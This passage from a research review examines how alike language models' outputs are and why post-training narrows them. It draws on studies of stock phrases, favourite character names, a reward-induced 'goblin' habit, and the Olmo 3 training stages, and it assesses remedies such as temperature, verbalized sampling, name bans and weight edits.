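One can also read the formula as comparing how much the prompt and the model each contribute. The embedding distance between two random answers is 0.895. It drops by 0.719 if they share a prompt, and by another 0.075 if they also share a model. N is the prompt's share of the total drop. By this reading, the prompt largely determines an answer's content, and the model largely determines whether it starts with a stock phrase.

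The table also shows that a model's habits persist when its text changes. When the same model answers the same prompt twice, the two answers share few word sequences (a distance of 0.837 out of a possible 1), but 92% of the time either both use headers or neither does.

Answers from different models are still 74% further apart than answers from the same model, so an N of 0.905 does not show that the models' answers are nearly interchangeable. Random pairs also push N towards 1 because they mostly concern different subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in the baseline of *Artificial Hivemind*. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures, and track change over time with the raw distances.

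### Whether models are growing more alike

Qiu and colleagues compared 15 of the models over time, one from each of five open families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) for each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, so the newer models were more self-consistent on most measures. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. For example, the distance in how common a model's words are fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within models but rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between them. The distance between models rose by 169% for the use of stock closings and fell by 40% for the use of lists.

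The cause of these changes is unclear because model size and design also changed within families. The Qwen models had 14 billion parameters in 2024 and 2025 but 9 billion in 2026, and the latest OLMo model had a new architecture. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe the trends without attributing them to any one factor. All 15 models are small, and all the prompts are in English.

The sample of models is also small. Five models a year make ten pairs, and each family is in four of them, so one developer's decision to drop "I hope this helps" could change the average considerably. The significance tests resampled prompts, so they don't show what the results would have been with five other families. Some of the measures overlap, such as the use of lists and the number of list items, so 14 of 21 is not a count of independent findings.

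Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the Alternative Uses Task with ten objects and on 100 real-world requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the average embedding distance between models from different providers in the same period. This distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the uses task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real-world requests.

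Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, to check that the result did not depend on a few large families. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts. However, the early periods contain few models and have the most influence on the slope. Patel and colleagues also did not control for answer length, and they embedded each list of uses as a single text, so a shift towards a common length or layout could explain part of the decline.

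The two studies agree where they measure the same thing. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6% over the same period. Models may be covering increasingly similar topics while making different specific points about them and presenting those points differently.

Greater repetition within each model can also make different models look more alike. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine distance between answers from models A and B is

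D_AB = (D_AA + D_BB) / 2 + |m_A − m_B|² / 2

where D_AA and D_BB are the average distances within each model, and m_A and m_B are the averages of their embeddings. The first term is the models' own variety and the second is the gap between their typical answers. In the data from Qiu and colleagues, variety within models accounts for 0.101 of the distance of 0.176, and the gap for the other 0.075. If the variety fell to 0.083 while the typical answers stayed as far apart as before, the distance between models would fall to 0.158, a drop of 10%.

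Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model and prompt, which they list as a limitation, so the decline they report could mean that models are converging, that each model is becoming more repetitive, or both. Their study also covers many more models, including large commercial ones, so the trend on other measures might differ from the one among the 15 small models.

### Favourite names and goblins

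Models from one company can also differ from version to version. *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, an early 2026 personal blog post by Smith, reported the results of about 37,500 requests to five Claude models for a randomly chosen male or female name. Given the simplest prompt for a male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times. Across all versions of the prompt, Haiku 4.5 chose "Sophie" for 19% of its female names, while Opus 4.6 chose "Lorraine" for 14.7%.

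The variety of names also changed. Sonnet 4.5 had an effective number of about 22 names, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had about 79. In nine of the 360 combinations of model and prompt that Smith tested, every answer was the same name, and all nine involved Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Someone used to getting "Marcus" from Opus 4.5 would have had no good reason to expect it as confidently from Opus 4.6.

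This is weaker evidence than the academic studies. The post comes from one person who analysed the data with help from Claude, and nobody appears to have repeated the test. Smith suggests at one point that Opus 4.5 gives "Marcus" a probability of 40%, which is incompatible with 100 identical answers in a row. Choosing a name at random also differs from naming a character in a story. Still, the counts are large, the test is easy to repeat, and 100 identical answers are unlikely to be a statistical fluke.

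A habit can also grow over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By these shares, goblins were about 80 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

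OpenAI traced the habit to the reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread when answers containing the words were used as examples in later training.

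OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

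OpenAI is reporting on its own product and gives only relative increases. A word that becomes almost three times as common may still be rare, so readers cannot calculate from these figures how likely the next answer is to mention a goblin. The account does show that a new version can inherit a habit even after its apparent source is gone, as GPT-5.5 did. Habits may also disappear between versions, as Claude's favourite names probably did in Opus 4.6.

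### What knowing the model is worth

The classifiers infer which model wrote an answer, while a forecaster has to predict the answer from the model. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If a model uses a rare word in 1% of its answers and no other model ever uses it, the word identifies the model whenever it appears, but it is absent from 99% of that model's answers. The 97.1% accuracy at naming the writer therefore doesn't measure how well anyone could predict the text.

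The distances from Qiu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of performance on the forward task, at least for features that an answer either has or lacks, where the distance is the share of answer pairs that disagree. The table compares three ways of guessing whether the next answer will have a feature: always choosing the option that is more common across all models, copying what a different model did with the same prompt, and copying what the same model did with it. If a share p of all answers has the feature, random pairs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which gives the first column.

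| The answer has | More common option | Another model's answer | The same model's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock opening | 77% | 68% | 93% |
| A stock closing | 79% | 70% | 90% |
| Headers | about 50% | 60% | 92% |
| Lists | 76% | 84% | 93% |

One earlier answer from the same model reduces errors in predicting openings from 23% to 7%, and errors in predicting headers from about half to 8%. For lists, another model's answer is already a good guide, because the prompt often determines whether a list makes sense. These reductions apply to prompts the model has already answered. They are probably smaller for new prompts, although Sun and colleagues' tests across collections suggest that much of a model's style carries over.

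Knowing the model helps less with predicting the plot. Gossip drives 64% of GPT stories, but it also drives about half the stories from other sources. Someone who knows only which model will write a story will still get most of the plot wrong.

When a provider replaces the model, all these rates become guesses about the new one. None of the studies measured how closely a model resembles its direct successor, so there is no general figure for how much of a forecast would still hold. A few prompts can show whether a strong habit has changed. If the old model began 90% of its answers with a stock phrase and ten varied prompts to the new one produce none, the habit has almost certainly changed, since the old rate would give that result once in ten billion tries. Weak habits take far more prompts to check, and it would take roughly a hundred new stories to tell reliably whether a model still used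 gossip in 64% of them or had fallen to 50%.

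## How training narrows what a model writes

A forecast of what a model will write may not hold for the next version if training made the output narrow, because further training could remove the narrowness, strengthen it or replace one favourite answer with another. Narrowness caused by the way people phrase their requests will remain after an update. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the same request to a base model and to assistants built from it.

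### Base models and their assistants

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on tasks that reward unpredictable output. It compared each of two Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to four assistants built from it. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from different stages of the Tulu 3 training recipe. The first had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the third had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

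They first asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly across the numbers. All the assistants favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models'. But 7 was already the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, and people tend to pick it too.

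When asked for ten numbers in one answer, the larger Tulu assistants spread their numbers slightly more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Their lists most often had no repeats, while lists from the base models and from a true random generator most often had three. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries. Avoiding repeats makes a list easier to predict, because after nine different numbers only two are left for the tenth.

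West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In hide-and-seek, the program searched whichever of seven places the model was most likely to choose. In rock paper scissors, it played the move that beats the model's most likely move. Each loss is therefore a correct prediction by an observer who knows the output distribution perfectly:

| Moves predicted correctly | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
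|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33.3% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base model | 47.9% | 49.4% | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tulu, SFT only | 51.4% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | 58.1% | 55.2% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu, full recipe | 61.4% | 55.9% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8% | 67.1% | 56.5% | 69.0% |

In hide-and-seek, the program found the larger assistants two to three times as often as it found their base model. SFT and DPO account for nearly all of the increase in the Tulu models. The results for rock paper scissors are less clear, because the larger SFT model was no easier to predict than the base model.

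The last task was to write four-line poems on everyday topics. Human judges compared fifteen poems on each of four topics, five from each of three 70B models. On every topic, the poem judged most original came from the base model, and the one judged most pleasant came from one of the other two models. The judges' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), and the base model's poems had the worst median preference rank. The sample is small, but the result suggests how training on people's preferences could make poems more conventional even if nobody intended it.

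Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found earlier evidence of narrowing in a less creative task. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, made the summaries much more alike in wording and in their embeddings than SFT alone did. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, hardly changed.

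### Why a taste for familiar text would narrow output

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, they will score a typical answer higher than an unusual one of the same quality, and training will push the model toward typical answers. Zhang and colleagues call the raters' preference typicality bias.

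To model it, they write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, gives to the answer. The weight α is positive if raters favour typical text. The full equation also has a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and so does not affect the choice between answers.

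Training looks for an output distribution π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and β sets how heavily training penalises the distance. The best possible distribution is

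π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Inserting the biased reward adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β). The result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same, so π ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a base model gives three equally good metaphors probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the effective number of metaphors falls from 2.8 to 1.9. Setting the temperature to one third would change these three probabilities in the same way. The order of the metaphors stays the same, as it did with the number 7 in the Llama models.

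If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep their relative shares. But output could still narrow without typicality bias if the reward model gives slightly higher scores to better answers. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by exp(2), or about 7.4.

### Evidence for the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* reports a test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt and having equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another (both ± 0.07), so it is very unlikely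 to be due to chance.

This shows that raters favoured text to which a base model assigns high probability, but not necessarily because it was familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if clearer answers are also more probable, some of the estimated α reflects a preference for quality. HelpSteer also isn't a collection of stories or poems, where the bias would matter most for creative output.

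The size of the effect is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average over an answer of n tokens, the weight in the formula should be α/n. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the exponent would be about 1.6 for a metaphor of 20 tokens but only 1.01 for a story of 800 tokens. This rough calculation combines numbers from two studies, but it implies that the measured bias may be too weak to explain repetitive stories by itself.

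Kirk and colleagues' results don't fit the formula neatly either. A larger β penalizes a model more for moving away from its reference, so it should preserve more variety. But when they increased β, summaries of the same post became even less varied, perhaps because real training may stop well short of the best possible distribution. They also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. On the two measures where RLHF reduced variety across different posts, the summaries picked this way were about as varied as the SFT model's own, or more varied. The reward model alone therefore can't explain that loss.

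### Testing the account on the lighthouse stories

Typicality bias makes common answers more common, and it can make even a rare kind of story dominate if every other kind is rarer. It could therefore explain the lighthouse stories, even though Hamilton and Mimno found few of them in Olmo 3's post-training data. Suppose a reference model writes lighthouse stories 3% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 other kinds. If each kind counts as one answer, an exponent of 2 raises the lighthouse share to 49%, and an exponent of 3 raises it to 97%.

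The account therefore works only if lighthouse stories are the kind the reference model writes most often for that prompt. If 6% of its stories were of another, equally good kind, an exponent of 3 would raise the lighthouse share only to about 11%, and the other kind would make up nearly all the rest. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the post-training stories into ten topics and found that lighthouse stories were scattered among them and dominated none. That counts against the account, although ten topics are too few to show which specific kind of story is most common. They also speculate that training steers Olmo away from fan fiction and adult material. If so, those stories would have a lower r_true in the formula, which could help the account by removing the lighthouse's main competitors.

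A word's frequency in training data also differs from the probability that a model uses it when asked for a story. A base model may rarely write about lighthouses in general but still do so often after "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished assistant, so an obvious next step would be to sample the Olmo base model and the SFT version on the same five prompts. If lighthouses were not already the most common setting in either model's stories, typicality bias would not be enough to explain their frequency in the assistant's.

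Preference data offers a second test. Raters with this bias should prefer the lighthouse story to an equally good alternative more than half the time. Hamilton and Mimno's counts can't show this because they leave out the rejected answers.

Names are harder to explain. "Elara" is practically absent from published novels, so familiarity from reading can't have led raters to prefer it. The name might still be likely in a base model's output for a certain kind of fantasy story, and raters might favour that kind of story. Alternatively, Olmo may have picked up the name from the models whose answers it learned to imitate, but that wouldn't explain where those models got it.

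### The stage at which variety disappears

Olmo 3's developers published the model after every stage of training, so researchers can see when it loses variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between them. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

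| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained from the base with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference data, so typicality bias in Olmo's own preference pairs can't have caused that loss. Typicality bias could still have had an indirect effect, because Think's SFT examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose own preference training may have narrowed what they write. The formula also doesn't apply to Think's final training stage, because its developers used no KL penalty there.

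Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT and gave it a second round of SFT with answers from more sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the number of models that wrote the training examples, and advise developers not to rely on only one or two.

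The advice is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because Instruct's examples also leave out the reasoning and include calls to software functions. A cleaner experiment would use the same prompts and vary only how many models answer them. The broader data also didn't lead to a more varied final model, as Instruct ended up slightly less varied than Think.

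Training also made stories less varied, but it greatly improved their quality. For prompts from a collection of amateur fiction, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely dissimilar ones, while both finished assistants' stories were as varied as about 2.6. A judge model chose the assistants' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge chose its stories over the base model's only about half the time.

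Think's stories were more similar than the base model's, but their wording was more varied. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. The base model probably scored low because it often repeated itself. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 for a fair comparison, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first was restricting Think's answers. Making it answer without reasoning hardly changed variety on nearly all tasks and often made the answers worse. Stories were a partial exception, as the average distance between them rose by 0.046, about 14% of what training had removed. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use can't fix it alone. Their results support the claim about the weights well. But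 they tried only one change to how the model answers and didn't reword the requests, so their results don't rule out that a different prompt would bring out more variety.

### Variety among good answers

A base model can score well on variety by writing stories that make no sense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore gave credit for differences only between answers that are also good. For stories, they had a language model rate each answer's quality V and the similarity Sim of each pair, both from 0 to 1, and scored the pair as

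V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

The study used 100 writing prompts to compare Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with assistants built from them. Without the quality ratings, the preference-trained models were less varied than the base models by 4.6 standard deviations. With the ratings, they were more varied than the base models by 1.5 standard deviations, and more varied than the models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by about the same margin.

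The reversal depends on how much weight quality gets. If a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and differ by 0.8, a pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.128. If an assistant's stories have twice the quality but differ only half as much, a pair scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.256, which is twice as high. This measure is sensible for someone who wants several usable stories from a fixed number of requests, but it misleads someone who wants to know how well one story predicts the next, because the score can rise with quality even while the stories become more predictable.

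Shypula and colleagues separated the two effects for computer programs, where quality is easier to check. They gave models 108 loosely specified programming tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and produced output. Two valid programs counted as duplicates if they gave the same results on every test. Preference-trained models produced more distinct valid programs than SFT models, but only because more of their programs were valid. Their valid programs contained more duplicates. Typicality bias would produce this result, since the formula concerns answers of equal quality, but small differences in the reward could too.

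Karouzos and colleagues made a similar comparison on six tasks with checkable answers. Among correct answers alone, the share of the lost variety that was still missing ranged from less than 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions, and was 57 to 64% on mathematics. There is no equivalent figure for stories, so we don't know how much of the narrowing in fiction comes from losing bad stories and how much from losing good ones.

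### What each cause implies for the next version

These causes imply different forecasts, although none of the researchers tested them on successive commercial models. If training sharpens preferences that the base model already has, a new assistant built on the same base should keep the same favourite answer, though perhaps at a different rate. For example, 7 was the favourite number after both Meta's training and Tulu's. A new base model could have a different favourite, and sharpening would magnify the change, so a model can be very predictable within a version and still change abruptly between versions. In the earlier example, suppose the new base gives the three metaphors probabilities of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After cubing, the old favourite falls from 78% to 40% and the second metaphor rises from 17% to 54%.

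If the habits come from SFT examples, they should depend more on the source of those examples than on the base model. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this, because copies of one base model became easy to tell apart after training on different models' answers. Changing the source could therefore change the habits, and training each version on its predecessor's answers could preserve them for years. The second round of SFT for Instruct shows that new examples can also make output more varied again.

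Habits that come from a reward can change when developers change how they score answers. On average, RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, compared with 88% for those rewarded for working code. But a habit may persist after the reward is removed, as with OpenAI's goblins, if answers that contain it have already entered the training data.

The loss of bad answers is probably the most stable kind of narrowing, because every developer wants to avoid incoherent stories. A forecaster can therefore expect the next version to write a competent story, but can't tell from this what the story will be about.

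Outsiders usually can't tell which cause is responsible, because developers rarely publish their base models and training data. When forecasting a new version's output, it is safer to assume that it will be narrower than a base model's than that the most common answer will stay the same. Even the amount of narrowing can change considerably, as it did for Claude Sonnet's random names in one update.

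## Whether prompts and sampling settings can widen the output

Few users can undo post-training's effect on a model's weights, but anyone can reword a prompt, and some services also let users adjust the sampling settings. If a small change of this kind restores variety, then the model's most common answer is specific to the prompt and settings that produced it, and a forecast based on that answer holds only for them.

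### Temperature

Raising the temperature, often called the "creativity parameter", did little to widen the range of a model's stories in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, generated 100 stories at each, and measured how far each was from the story that greedy decoding produces. Stories written at high temperatures were only slightly further away than the others, and the ranges overlapped heavily. A small sample was more likely to include an unusual story at a high temperature, but raising the temperature did not produce new kinds of story.

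Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and the difficulty of following the story rose by 0.24. Both estimates are imprecise and come from one prompt and one old model. The researchers also kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which limits the effect of a high temperature.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) also found that varying the temperature made a difference to only one of three versions of Olmo 3. Users of the strongest models often can't change the temperature. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which compares ways of diversifying output, leaves out high-temperature methods for commercial models because their interfaces don't let users change the temperature when the model reasons before answering.

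Temperature has little effect on ideas because it applies equally to every token, while the main idea of a story depends on only a few. Suppose a model chooses to write about a lighthouse rather than one alternative with a probability of 95%. At each of 500 other points, it chooses a sensible word over a nonsensical one with a probability of 99.5%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the lighthouse's probability only to 88%, but raises the expected number of nonsensical words from 2.5 to about 14. A temperature high enough to make the model regularly choose the other idea would therefore also make the text incoherent.

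Different openings can also lead to the same idea. If a metaphor can start with "Time is" or "Like a" and both usually lead to a river, swapping them changes only the wording. To address this, *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) proposes first sampling a few keywords or a summary at a higher temperature, then having the model write the full answer from them, so that the extra randomness affects the idea.

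### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who traced narrow output to raters' taste for typical text, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for a set of answers and a probability for each. One of their examples is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A longer version also tells the model how common the answers should be. Adapted to a single request, it might read:

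> Write five different short stories about a bear. Give the probability of each, and include only stories with a probability below 0.10.

Lowering the limit makes the answers more varied. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they are not measurements of its output distribution, and the method can work even if they are inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical reply. On their account, a request for one joke gets a stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a varied set. They tested this by asking models to name one American state at a time, and the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed the states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

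For creative writing, they used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes and collected 30 answers per prompt. Verbalized sampling raised the average embedding distance between answers to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | A plain list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
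|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list of jokes brings more than 90% of the gain in variety from verbalized sampling, so also asking for each joke's probability adds little. A plain list hardly helps with stories. In one published example, three stories requested directly, which had to start "Without a goodbye", all continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

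Verbalized sampling makes answers differ more between replies as well as within them, so its effect can't come only from the model seeing what it has already written in the same reply. On a large Tulu model, it raised the diversity score of poems from 10.8% with direct requests to about 30%, where 100% means nothing in common. With 30 poems in replies of five, only 60 of the 435 pairs come from the same reply. Even if poems within a reply had nothing in common, the score could reach only about 23% unless poems from different replies also differed more. The base model scored 45.4%, so the method recovered much of the lost variety but not all of it.

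The standard version somewhat lowers quality, as scored by a judge model, and the loss is greater for smaller models. Larger models' scores improved instead when they reasoned first or were asked for further sets in the same conversation. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The researchers asked for only five answers at a time because quality falls when a reply contains too many.

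In an independent study, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for a full list of answers, or worse. This fits the ratings for jokes better than those for stories. The choice of model also mattered. They scored sets of 50 answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. On questions from real users, the best of 18 open models scored 23.8% on average, while picking the best model for each question in hindsight would have scored 33.0%.

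### Forbidding the favourite names

A user who is tired of the name Elara can forbid it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested whether this works by comparing eight ways of naming characters. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories with a total of 88,919 characters. Each story had to include five pictograms in a given order, and the model received them as an image or as a list of words.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the slight average increase could be due to chance. Telling each model not to use its own 20 most common names worked much better. The researchers also tested a method they call speculative naming. The model writes the story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and software selects one set. In the strictest version, the software keeps a count of names and rejects any name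 that reaches 2% of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run.

| | Two random characters share a name | Share of the most common name | Names found in US birth records (English stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.3% | 21–23% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 8% | 20% |
| Names by verbalized sampling | 0.8% | 4.6% | 43% |
| The same with a strict count | 0.4% | 2.6% | 44% |

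Under the ban, the models developed new favourite names. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock, Ministral 3 14B replaced Elias with Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 35B replaced Elara with Zog. A version of Gemma already trained to avoid overused phrases settled on Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3 70B seldom names its characters, but with a ban list it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Its rate of shared names rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

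Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that bans only displace repetition. Their figures support a weaker claim. The ban lowered the rate of shared names by 78%, and only about a sixth of the repetition it removed came back under new names. But that rate depends on the squares of the names' shares, so moderately common names add little to it. The most common name's share fell less, by about two thirds, from 21–23% to 8%. Many of the replacement names were also invented, a problem the other methods mostly avoided. In German stories, the share of names found in a birth register fell from 43% to 9%.

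Another independent test of verbalized sampling, in the third row of the table, had a favourable result, with a fall of 89%. Some of that comes from naming the characters in a separate step, which reduced repetition even without probabilities. However, the method does not keep track of earlier outputs. In a run of 209 stories by a small Qwen model, Elara remained the most common name throughout, given to 9 to 12% of the characters. Once the software kept count of the names, a different name was the most common, at 4 to 6%. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports more generally that methods that diversify a small set of answers begin to repeat themselves in long sessions.

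Stories with varied names can still be similar to one another. Removing the pictograms from the prompt raised the average similarity between stories from 0.271 to 0.312, and adding an instruction to avoid clichéd names lowered it only to 0.309. Supplying specific material seems to help more than asking for originality. In four of five model families, names repeated less when the pictograms were given as an image than when they were given as a list of words.

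### Changing the weights

Anyone who has a copy of an open model can also alter the model itself. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, looked for weights that matter more when a model receives a creative instruction, such as "Surprise me", than when it receives a plain one, such as "Be precise". They scored the weight W_ij, which carries input x_j, as

S_ij = Σ |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

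where the sum runs over all tokens of the instructions. They then took the weights with the highest scores for creative instructions, left out those that also scored high for plain ones, and multiplied the rest by a factor slightly or substantially above 1, depending on the setting. The method needs no further training and no examples of creative answers.

The researchers tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the Divergent Association Task, the altered models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for unaltered models given special prompts. Altering a model raised its score by up to 14 percentile points. Changing temperature, top-p and top-k also did less than altering the models. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best setting for each model using the same test.

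The word lists also became less repetitive. The share of each model's output made up by its ten most common words fell from an average of 25.5% to about 15%. Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, rose by 0.59, which multiplies the effective number of words by exp(0.59), or about 1.8.

The researchers kept the settings chosen on the word test for two other tasks, so those results are a fairer check. They had 720 people rate alternative uses for objects and ideas for game-show challenges. Originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges, but the uses became less practical. Answers from the same model remained nearly as repetitive, with embedding similarity falling by only 2.4% for uses and 5.5% for challenges. The raters saw only 20 altered and 20 ordinary texts per model and task, so a few striking texts could have influenced the averages.

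The altered models scored about 3 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers tried to avoid changing the weights that matter for that test, the drop was 0.7 points larger.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changes the weights rather than the prompt, by putting some of the base model's layers back into the finished assistant. On questions with many correct answers, this made the answers more varied while keeping them accurate, and the advantage remained when both versions used verbalized sampling, a prompting method. Changing the prompt and changing the weights therefore seem to offer partly separate gains. For a forecaster, a model with altered weights is a different model, so samples from the original no longer describe it.

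### Why two studies of prompting disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues write that prompting "reliably" increases the variety of metaphors, while Thennal D K and Hatzel find that common remedies do little for stories. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Thennal D K and Hatzel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A metaphor on a given topic | A story of a few hundred words on a given premise |
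| Remedy | A reworded request, such as one with a poet persona | A request to differ from the earlier stories, or new sampling settings |
| Measure | Average embedding distance | Which of two stories is closer in plot to a third |
| Yardstick | The same models with a plain prompt | Stories by people |

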